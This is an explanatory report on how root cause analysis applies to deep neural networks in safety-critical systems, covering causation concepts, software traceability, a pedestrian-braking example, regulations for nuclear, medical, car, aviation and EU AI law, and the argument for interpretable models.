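# Root cause analysis requirements and deep neural networks in safety-critical systems

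## What root cause analysis is and why neural networks make it hard

Root cause analysis is an investigation into why a failure happened and what must change to keep it from happening again. Engineers use it after plane crashes, rocket losses and reactor faults, and hospitals have adopted it for surgical errors. Electropedia's *root cause analysis* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines it as a search for the cause of a failure so that the cause can be removed by changing a design, process or procedure.

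A deep neural network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next, to fit data. Carmakers use such networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and aircraft suppliers have begun to try them in tools that advise pilots. Nobody writes down the steps a network takes from image to answer, so when the answer is wrong, there is no written step to find and correct. Yet safety rules for aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants often require a firm to find the cause of a failure and show that its fix prevents a repeat. People who work on the problem disagree about how to resolve this conflict. Some would use only models that a person can read, and some would judge a system by its safety record. Others would trace failures to the data and the development process, require explanations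 in the hope that researchers learn to produce them, or let the network act only within limits that engineers have verified.

### What counts as a cause

NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) uses a blown fuse to explain proximate, intermediate and root causes. The blown fuse is the proximate cause of the lights going out, and a new fuse brings them back until it blows too. The intermediate cause is a short circuit, which an electrician can repair. The short circuit may in turn result from a maintenance budget too small to keep the wiring in order. That budget is the root cause, because other wires will fail as long as it stays too small.

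At each step, the analyst asks whether correcting or avoiding something would have prevented the failure. If so, it is a cause. A contributing factor may have made the failure more likely, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent it. Accidents sometimes destroy the evidence needed to establish a cause with certainty, in which case the analyst may call a cause "probable" if more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

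French (2021), in *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk*, a presentation from NASA's Safety Center, tests a proposed cause with three questions. Did it come before the effect, or at the same time and place? Was it necessary? Was it sufficient by itself? Few single events are sufficient by themselves. For example, a short circuit blows a fuse only if the power is on. French therefore has investigators assemble the smallest set of events and conditions that together suffice. Every member of that set is necessary, so removing any one should prevent the effect. An investigation can thus name several causes without contradicting itself, and a fix need not address all of them.

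An investigation could go on asking "why" forever, so French also lists points where the investigator may stop: the organisational factors behind the failure, a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, a condition that is not an anomaly, or the end of the data. NASA's (2017) rules for mishap investigations define a root cause as an organisational factor, so a wrong line of code could only be an intermediate cause. Duphily (2014), in *Root Cause Investigation (RCI) Best Practices Guide Product Overview*, written for the US space industry, uses a looser definition that covers any ultimate cause whose removal would have prevented the failure.

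Engineers who try to list failures before they happen use two more terms. A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself, and a failure mechanism is the process that causes it. Sources apply these terms inconsistently. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a NASA handbook, gives a short circuit as an example of a mechanism, while the glossary in IISE's *Quality Assurance & Reliability* gives it as an example of a mode. In hardware the mechanism is usually physical or chemical, such as a seal hardening or a wire corroding. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry now marked obsolete, also allows for logical mechanisms. Software belongs in this category because code does not wear out, and a mistake in it has been there since someone wrote it.

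Finding a cause whose removal prevents a repeat is harder than the fuse example suggests. In February 2009, a Taurus XL rocket lost a NASA climate satellite because the fairing, the clamshell that covers the satellite during ascent, did not separate. Investigators identified four possible root causes, by Duphily's account, and engineers took corrective action. The rocket's maker replaced the whole system that triggers separation, and the new system had since flown three times, Scientific American reported. In March 2011, the fairing on another Taurus XL stuck, and a second satellite was lost. NASA did not conclude until years later that the technical root cause was faulty aluminium in the joint that should have broken open. The aluminium came from a supplier that had falsified test certificates. The supplier disputes NASA's position, apart from the facts it admitted in its settlement with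 prosecutors. The two losses came to more than $700 million.

### The objection to single causes

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name is part of the problem, because it suggests a single cause at the end of a linear chain of events and so leads hospital investigators to report a simple story when many things had interacted. They describe a cataract operation in which the surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The inquiry found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

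Weak fixes of this kind are common. *It's time to step it up*, a 2020 paper on health care investigations, cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most of the solutions were training, process changes and policy reminders. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 literature review on mental health services, found that root cause analysis was the dominant method and that the main complaint about it was that it oversimplified causation.

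Accident researcher Nancy Leveson of MIT treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole system of people, machines and managers, and considers the choice of one "root" largely arbitrary. Sidney Dekker of Griffith University, who also studies accidents, argues that investigators construct a cause from the evidence more than they find it.

The practice of accident boards partly fits this view. The US National Transportation Safety Board issues a "probable cause" and often lists contributing factors with it. According to *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report from Harvard's Belfer Center, an aviation accident never has a single root cause, because designers have already eliminated the single points of failure. The report uses "contributing factor" more broadly than NASA does, to include some factors whose correction alone may have prevented the accident.

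The objection applies more to practice than to the definitions. Investigators following NASA's documents should expect several root causes, and Duphily's guide says there is "almost always more than one". But *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a US Department of Energy text, tells investigators to select the single root cause whose correction will prevent recurrence and have the widest effect. For neural networks, the objection is a useful warning against ending the investigation at the model. A crash that results from a network's mistake usually also results from someone's decision to install the network without a backup, and both meet the test for a cause.

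### How software engineers keep causes findable

Much of the documentation for safety-critical software also helps investigators find the cause of a failure. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the process under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Engineers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. They also record the links between the requirements and the code. A link can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement it serves. Engineers can use these links to find code that has no requirement, which may be superfluous or add unwanted behaviour, and requirements that have no code, often because somebody forgot to write it. After a failure, an investigator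 can follow the links backwards from the faulty behaviour to the function and then to the requirement that was supposed to justify it.

With a neural network, the traceability chain breaks at the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl reason that engineers turn to a network because they cannot divide "recognise a pedestrian" into steps precise enough to program. Training does not produce code in the usual sense, since it changes only the network's weights, which are values in memory. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these values and so cannot link a given weight to a given requirement. Engineers can trace requirements to the training pictures instead, but only loosely. If the function has to work in towns, every picture shows a town, so linking that requirement to the entire dataset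 does not justify any particular picture.

Structural coverage, the second aid, measures how much of a program the tests have run. An ordinary program branches, and each test takes one path through it. A line that no test has reached may hide unexamined behaviour, so engineers write a test that reaches it or remove the line. In a network, every input exercises all the units to some degree. One test case is therefore enough for 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, and the figure does not help predict how the network will handle the next image. Investigators also cannot narrow their search to the few functions that ran on the day of the accident, as they could with ordinary code, because the whole network was involved.

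How much of this evidence a component needs depends on its grade. Aviation uses design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The car standard ISO 26262 uses grades from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers determine the ISO 26262 grade from the probability of exposure to the hazard, the driver's chance of controlling it and the severity of the possible harm. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), which draws on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, reports that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. The standard calls for code inspection and structural coverage, but a network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

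The grading still applies to neural networks because it depends on what a failure could do, regardless of how the component works. A network that controls braking therefore gets a high grade, and its makers must then provide kinds of evidence that they either cannot produce or can produce so easily that the evidence means nothing.

### One braking failure, with two different causes

Suppose a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet evening. It brakes too late and hits a man crossing the road under an umbrella.

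In the first version, the fault is in ordinary code. The program calculates two stopping distances, 14 metres from a standard figure for dry roads and 24 metres from the grip it measures at the wheels. A requirement says to use the longer one, but the programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than", so the program uses the shorter. On dry roads the two distances agree, so nobody notices the error. Investigators replay the log, see the program choose 14, and find the faulty comparison, with the requirement number in a comment above it. They reverse the sign and replay the log, and the car brakes at 24 metres. They also know that the fault does harm whenever the grip is worse than the standard figure, and only then. They can then ask why nobody in the organisation tested the car on a wet road, or why nobody followed up a branch that the coverage report listed as never run.

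In the second version, the braking code is correct and a deep neural network detects the pedestrians. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score passes 0.5. The man under the umbrella scores 0.3 until he is 14 metres away. The investigators replay the log and get 0.3 again, but they can't find a faulty step because the network did all of its millions of multiplications and additions correctly. It may not have violated a requirement either. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that nobody can expect a network to pass every test. If the requirement was to detect 99 of every 100 pedestrians, the network could miss this man and still meet it.

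The investigators can still state a cause, and they can do so at three levels.

A *module-level cause* identifies which part of the system did what. For example, the detector scored a pedestrian too low, so the car did not brake in time. This passes the basic test, since a higher score would have prevented the collision. But the only repair that follows from it is lowering the threshold, which will also make the car brake for more things that are not pedestrians. The Department of Energy guidance does not allow the analysis to stop here, because it requires the root cause to explain the direct cause rather than repeat it.

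A *data or process cause* lies in how people made the model, which they can change. Perhaps the training pictures contained hardly any umbrellas, the people who labelled them skipped half-hidden figures, or the requirements left out rain. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers typically cannot understand a finished network without looking at the changes that led to it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect records of data and training runs to help engineers find the root causes of anomalies. But a test for this kind of cause is harder to interpret, because retraining can shift weights throughout the network. If the man scores 0.8 after retraining with new umbrella pictures, the pictures may be the reason, or some other effect of the retraining may be. The engineers would have to retrain again without those pictures to find out. The new network may also miss a cyclist whom the old one detected.

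An *internal cause* is the computation inside the network that produced the wrong output. For example, the score may depend mostly on units that respond to the outline of a head and shoulders, which an umbrella hides. Engineers who knew this could predict other failures, such as with wide hats or boxes carried on the head, just as finding the reversed comparison let them predict failures on every wet road. Finding an internal cause requires interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The word also refers to research on increasing that understanding. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward lists accident investigation among the uses of explaining single decisions, and adds that interpreting a model may expose gaps in its data. Finding an internal cause can therefore help engineers find a data cause.

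In NASA's terms, the internal cause would be an intermediate cause, between the low score and, for example, a manager's decision to collect pictures only in fair weather. An investigator who used French's stopping points could reach that decision without learning what the network had computed.

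## What regulators require after a failure

None of the main safety rules for nuclear plants, medical devices, cars or aircraft expressly requires a firm to explain the computation inside a neural network. Most require the firm to identify a cause but don't specify how deep the analysis must go. Regulators can ask for more in a particular case, as the US car regulator did with the robotaxi company Waymo in December 2025. The European aviation regulator has come closest to asking how a network works internally, but its guidance covers what applicants should show before approval and is not yet binding.

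### Nuclear plants and medical devices

US nuclear law has the strictest wording. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires operators to promptly identify and correct conditions "adverse to quality", such as a malfunction or a defective part, in equipment that a plant relies on for safety. If the condition is significant, they must also determine its cause and take corrective action "to preclude repetition". They must document the cause and the action and report both to management.

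Criterion XVI does not define "cause" or use the phrase "root cause". Suppose a network monitors a cooling pump's sound for worn bearings and misses one. The operator could report a data or process cause, such as that the training recordings contained no bearing worn in that way, then retrain the network and test it on the old recording. The wording does not rule this out. The requirement concerning "repetition" is harder to satisfy. The engineers can show that the new network catches this bearing, but the next one will sound slightly different, and without an internal cause they have little basis for predicting which sounds the network will miss. They might do better to change the installation, for example by adding an ordinary vibration alarm that stops the pump regardless of the network's output. The network could then miss another bearing without the same consequence, even if nobody had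 explained the first miss. In practice, the criterion may affect how a plant uses a network more than how well its engineers understand it.

Makers of medical devices have a similar duty. Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. Clause 8.5.2 requires makers to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not recur, with action proportionate to the nonconformity's effects. They need a written procedure for determining causes, deciding whether to act, and reviewing whether the action worked. They must also verify that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance. This may be the hardest part of the clause to meet for a neural network, because retraining can cause new errors.

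The clause has a gap for neural networks because it applies only to nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. As with the pedestrian detector, a single missed tumour is arguably within the specification if the maker promised to find only 95 in every 100. The maker must still handle any complaint about the missed tumour, and the standard requires it to either investigate or document a reason for not investigating. That reason could be that the device performed within its stated accuracy. A maker of ordinary software would find it much harder to argue that its specification allowed for a bug.

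### Car recalls and the letter to Waymo

Under the US recall regulation 49 CFR 573.6, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The manufacturer must describe the "nature and physical location (if applicable)" of the defect, the risk it creates, the events that led to the finding and the planned remedy. The reporting form has a box for the cause, but the regulation does not prescribe how far back the manufacturer must trace it.

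NHTSA can establish a defect without identifying the engineering failure behind it. In 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from the performance record alone. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid a recall by showing that nobody understands why its network fails.

NHTSA can ask for much more in an investigation. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) sent Waymo questions about how its cars behave around stopped school buses. In the incident that prompted the investigation, a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a bus near students who were getting off, and turned left past the extended stop arm. Waymo announced a software recall within days of receiving the questions.

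Item 6 of the letter required Waymo to identify "causal and contributing factors" for each complaint, report or claim it knew of. Waymo also had to state whether any system was in a degraded state at the time and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to operate in. Item 8 required video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds beforehand, and a synchronised rendering of the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed and acceleration.

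Item 8(e) comes closest to the disputed question. NHTSA asked for a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or potential traffic violation. Where the driving behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo had to add views of "additional perception, planning, or other elements" that influenced the decision. "Interpretable" here means that someone watching the video could make sense of what the car did, though a machine learning researcher might read the request as a demand for an interpretable network. The extra views might show that the car had recognised the bus and planned to pass it anyway, or that it had never recognised the bus, and either would be a module-level cause. "Other elements" is broad enough to include the units inside a network, but a plot of their activity would not help a viewer much, and NHTSA did not ask for one.

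Item 12 nominally goes further, requiring Waymo to give its assessment of the causal or contributory factors, failure mechanisms and failure modes for each type of behaviour under investigation. The failure mode here is that the car passes a bus whose stop arm is out. On the strictest reading, if a network produced that behaviour, the failure mechanism would be a cause inside the network. But the letter does not define "failure mechanism", and engineers use the term inconsistently. If Waymo answered that its planning software misjudged when the bus had finished unloading, NHTSA would struggle to show from the letter alone that the answer was incomplete.

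Under item 10, Waymo also had to list every relevant design change since 4 March 2020, with the reason for it and the software versions before and after. Under item 9, it had to describe every relevant test and analysis, including those still planned, and hand over the documents, including drafts. If Waymo's engineers had already traced the behaviour to something inside a network, NHTSA would see their work, but nothing in the letter clearly obliges them to try if they had not.

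NHTSA's letter is binding only on Waymo. The agency sent it under a statute that lets it demand information in an investigation. A company that fails to answer fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Other robotaxi companies can read the letter as a sign of what NHTSA may ask them.

### What aircraft makers must prepare before an accident

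After an air accident, a public authority investigates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the investigation's sole objective is to prevent future accidents, "without apportioning blame or liability". *Understanding aircraft accident investigations*, a public guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and writes much of the detailed regulation, lists the root cause and contributing factors among investigators' conclusions. The investigators did not build the aircraft, so they depend on what it recorded and on what its makers can tell them. For a neural network, much of this information has to be arranged for before the aircraft enters service.

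The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out nine objectives for explainability, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. Explainability is the regulators' term for giving people usable information on how a system produces its results. EASA deals separately with pilots, who need this information while using the system. The nine objectives are mainly for people who examine the system during development or after an event. EASA names engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and expects them to need "a deep insight" into the system.

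Under EXP-01, the applicant lists the people who need explanations and the expertise it expects them to have. Under EXP-02, it identifies what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias in the trained model, and support the case that the network has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant documents the methods that will meet these needs.

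EASA's examples for EXP-03 are interpretability methods. Some describe the network as a whole, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate a particular unit. Others describe a single output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. For the pedestrian under the umbrella, a saliency map might suggest that the detector relies on seeing a head and shoulders, which would at least point towards an internal cause. But EASA calls its list illustrative and describes explainability as "a key area for current research". EXP-03 does not specify how accurate an explanation must be, so an applicant could document a method that produces convincing pictures and still learn little about what the network computes.

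The next five objectives deal with warning signs. The system should be able to indicate its confidence in an output (EXP-04). It should also monitor whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06), and whether its confidence is high enough (EXP-07). The results of this monitoring go into the recorded data (EXP-08). After an accident, an investigator could use them to see whether the network was working outside the conditions it was designed for. They would help less if the network had produced a wrong output with high confidence in an ordinary scene.

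EXP-09 is the objective most directly about investigation. Under it, the applicant should make it possible to record and retrieve the data needed to explain what the system did and how its user dealt with it. EASA suggests that, after an accident, the record should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, see where cooperation between the system and its user broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident. On an aircraft, the data should go to a crashworthy memory that keeps it for long periods without power, and the applicant should supply tools to convert it into a form people can analyse.

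EASA does not ask for a recording of the network's intermediate calculations, but investigators who have the exact inputs and the same version of the network can usually run it again and recover the value of every unit. They could therefore use the record required by EXP-09 to look for an internal cause, though nobody would be obliged to find one.

EASA calls its planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model "learning assurance" and considers them a precondition for explainability. It concedes that they may not make "the inner design of the ML model" transparent enough, particularly for neural networks. The nine objectives only partly address this problem. The concept paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", although EASA may refer to it in an individual certification project, which would give it more weight for that applicant.

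### The newer aviation proposals

EASA has since begun to turn this work into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and as a framework that it could later extend to other parts of aviation. In statements to the trade press for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations.

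The proposal would also stop safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. EASA's stated reason is to keep innovation within manageable boundaries, but the rule would also help investigators. A network that kept adjusting its weights in flight might have changed by the time anybody examined it, and rerunning the recorded inputs would then prove little about how it behaved during the failure.

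The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than records. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep neural networks. EASA (2026) was more flexible in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, saying that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". An applicant might then have to explain one function in great detail and another hardly at all.

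On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent. If nobody was on board to describe what the system did, an investigation would depend more on recorded data. In the second issue, EASA had already written that it expected engineers and investigators to need explainability at every level from 1 to 3, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is.

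The rules that would make these ideas binding across aviation are not yet in place. NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is supposed to connect it to the regulations for each domain. EASA lists rules on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected. When the first proposal appeared, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second would follow in 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

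### General AI and machinery law in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The causal link is between the system as a whole and the harm, so a provider can report that its system's output led to an injury before it knows why the system produced that output.

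Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for neural networks because the quickest repair is often to retrain the network, and a developer who overwrites the old weights destroys the version that failed. Keeping an exact copy would presumably avoid this.

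Article 73 covers fewer products than its wording suggests. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector laws. For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that firms need to comply were late. IntuitionLabs, a software company, gives the latest application dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

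The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for convenience or user assistance does not count. How a provider describes a system can therefore affect the provider's duties after an accident.

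Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing from the trade union side in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to how the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applied to it directly, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani also fear that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. An emergency brake whose stated purpose is to prevent collisions should still qualify under the current wording, but a maker could try to present a similar function as driver assistance.

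The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply from January 2027. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, a phrase aimed at some uses of machine learning, it requires the control system to be able to record data on its safety-related decision-making. The manufacturer must ensure that the data remains available for a year, but the data serves only to demonstrate that the machine conforms to the rules, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision would not give the forklift driver in the example a right to the data. It is also unclear how much of a decision the data must capture, so a log of what the network detected and when the brake engaged might be enough.

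The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come closer to the vocabulary of accident investigation. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable of these models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply, and it calls for "a root cause analysis". The provider describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If a user had tricked a model into helping with a cyberattack, for example, the analysis would cover the user's prompts, the model's answers and the filter that failed to block them. A cause inside the model would also be a contributing factor, but the code names only inputs and safeguards. Providers have between two and fifteen days to file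 the first report, depending on the harm, and must file the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In the table, "depth open" means that the text requires a cause but does not specify whether it must be a module-level cause, a data or process cause, or an internal cause.

| Rule | Trigger | Level of cause or explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After a failure** | | | |
| Nuclear: 10 CFR 50 Appendix B, Criterion XVI | Significant condition adverse to quality | The cause, plus action that precludes repetition; depth open | Binding |
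| Medical devices: ISO 13485, clause 8.5.2 | Nonconformity | Causes, in proportion to the effects; depth open | Binding in the US |
| Cars: 49 CFR 573.6 | Manufacturer finds a safety defect | Description of the defect and remedy; no set depth of cause | Binding |
| Cars: NHTSA letter, items 6, 8 and 12 | Investigation of school bus incidents | Module-level account of decisions; failure mechanisms, without a definition | Binding on Waymo |
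| Aviation: Regulation 996/2010 | Accident or serious incident | Causes that the public investigators establish; depth open | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Link between system and harm, then an investigation; depth open | Binding, but high-risk rules postponed |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | Root cause analysis of outputs, inputs and safeguards | Voluntary |
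| **Before approval or sale** | | | |
| Aviation: EASA objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 | Application for approval | Explanation methods, monitoring and accident data; no internal cause | Guidance |
| Aviation: NPA 2025-07 | Planned use of AI in aviation | Traceable records that support investigations | Proposal |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Sale or first use of a machine with self-evolving behaviour | Data on safety-related decisions; no cause | Binding from January 2027 |

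## The view that readable models should replace neural networks

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that where a mistake could do serious harm, developers should start with an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly. She argues against training a network first and then documenting methods for explaining it, which EASA's guidance would let an applicant do. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who has built interpretable models for problems in medicine, criminal justice and electricity supply.

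### The case against explaining a network afterwards

An explanation added afterwards is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of a neural network. The two cannot agree in every case, or people could discard the network and use the simpler model. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even where they agree, the explanation may not show how the network reached its output, since two models can produce the same output in different ways.

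Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude that the first model uses race too. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its journalists fitted a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the workings of COMPAS are secret.

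An explanation of the pedestrian detector could be wrong in the same way. Because people mostly carry umbrellas in dull weather, the explanation might attribute the low score for the man under the umbrella to the dark scene, when the network had failed to find his head. Engineers who believed the explanation would collect more night pictures, and the detector would still miss people under umbrellas by day.

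If engineers fix a neural network's failure without knowing its internal cause, they may discover related failures only as they happen. When each of those failures could kill someone, it is reasonable to insist on a readable model instead, however well the network has performed so far.

Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. By her definition, a black box is a model that people cannot understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither rule would require anyone to accept a less accurate model, so their effect depends on how often an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy.

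### How readable models work

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that a computer tries in order. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

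An algorithm called CORELS found those rules. It minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and older methods that added one condition at a time could produce 200 conditions when five were enough. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. If the second rule leads to a bad decision, an investigator can name everyone else it affects, which the investigators of the pedestrian detector could not do.

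A *sparse decision tree* applies a few tests to an input, and each result determines the next test. The path through the tree is the full reason for the output.

A *generalized additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each curve can have any shape, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. A GA2M, a more flexible version, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can inspect as coloured maps. In a model of pneumonia deaths described below, the average patient's score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of dying. Being 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average scores −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. A doctor who thinks that figure is wrong can check each term to find the one they disagree with.

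In a *knowledge-based system*, people write down facts and rules, and a program derives conclusions from them. A rule might require a car to stop if the vehicle ahead is a school bus and its stop arm is out. The program can list the rules it used, so an investigator can see whether one was wrong or missing. EASA's proposed third issue covers these systems under the name symbolic AI. In *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Horrocks (2026) says the difficulty is proving how the cars think. Horrocks is an Oxford computer scientist with a commercial interest in the question, having co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned company that sells a knowledge-based reasoning engine.

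Writing rules by hand is slow, but an AI could write an explicit controller, an ordinary program that engineers then inspect, test and link to requirements. It would not matter that a network had written the program, as long as only the program ran in the car. Length would still limit this approach, because a million lines of conditions are not much easier to read than a million weights. The program would also need inputs from another component, since a rule about stop arms works only if something else has found the stop arm in the camera image.

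### What a readable model revealed about pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large health care project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

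A different model, made of readable rules, had alarmed them because one rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

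The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern and knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets to train additive models. It had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also tried a much larger task with 3,956 inputs, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The two unreadable methods in their comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, both combine many decision trees.

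| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found that additive models were about as accurate as neural networks.

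The GA2M had learned the false lesson about asthma too, but anyone looking at the asthma term could see it. Doctors could set the term to zero or redraw it. The model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers had not noticed in the original project. An odd gap in the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, because hospitals had entered normal readings as zero. In root cause analysis, the asthma term was an internal cause, and it led the researchers to a data cause, which was that the model could not take into account how doctors had treated each patient.

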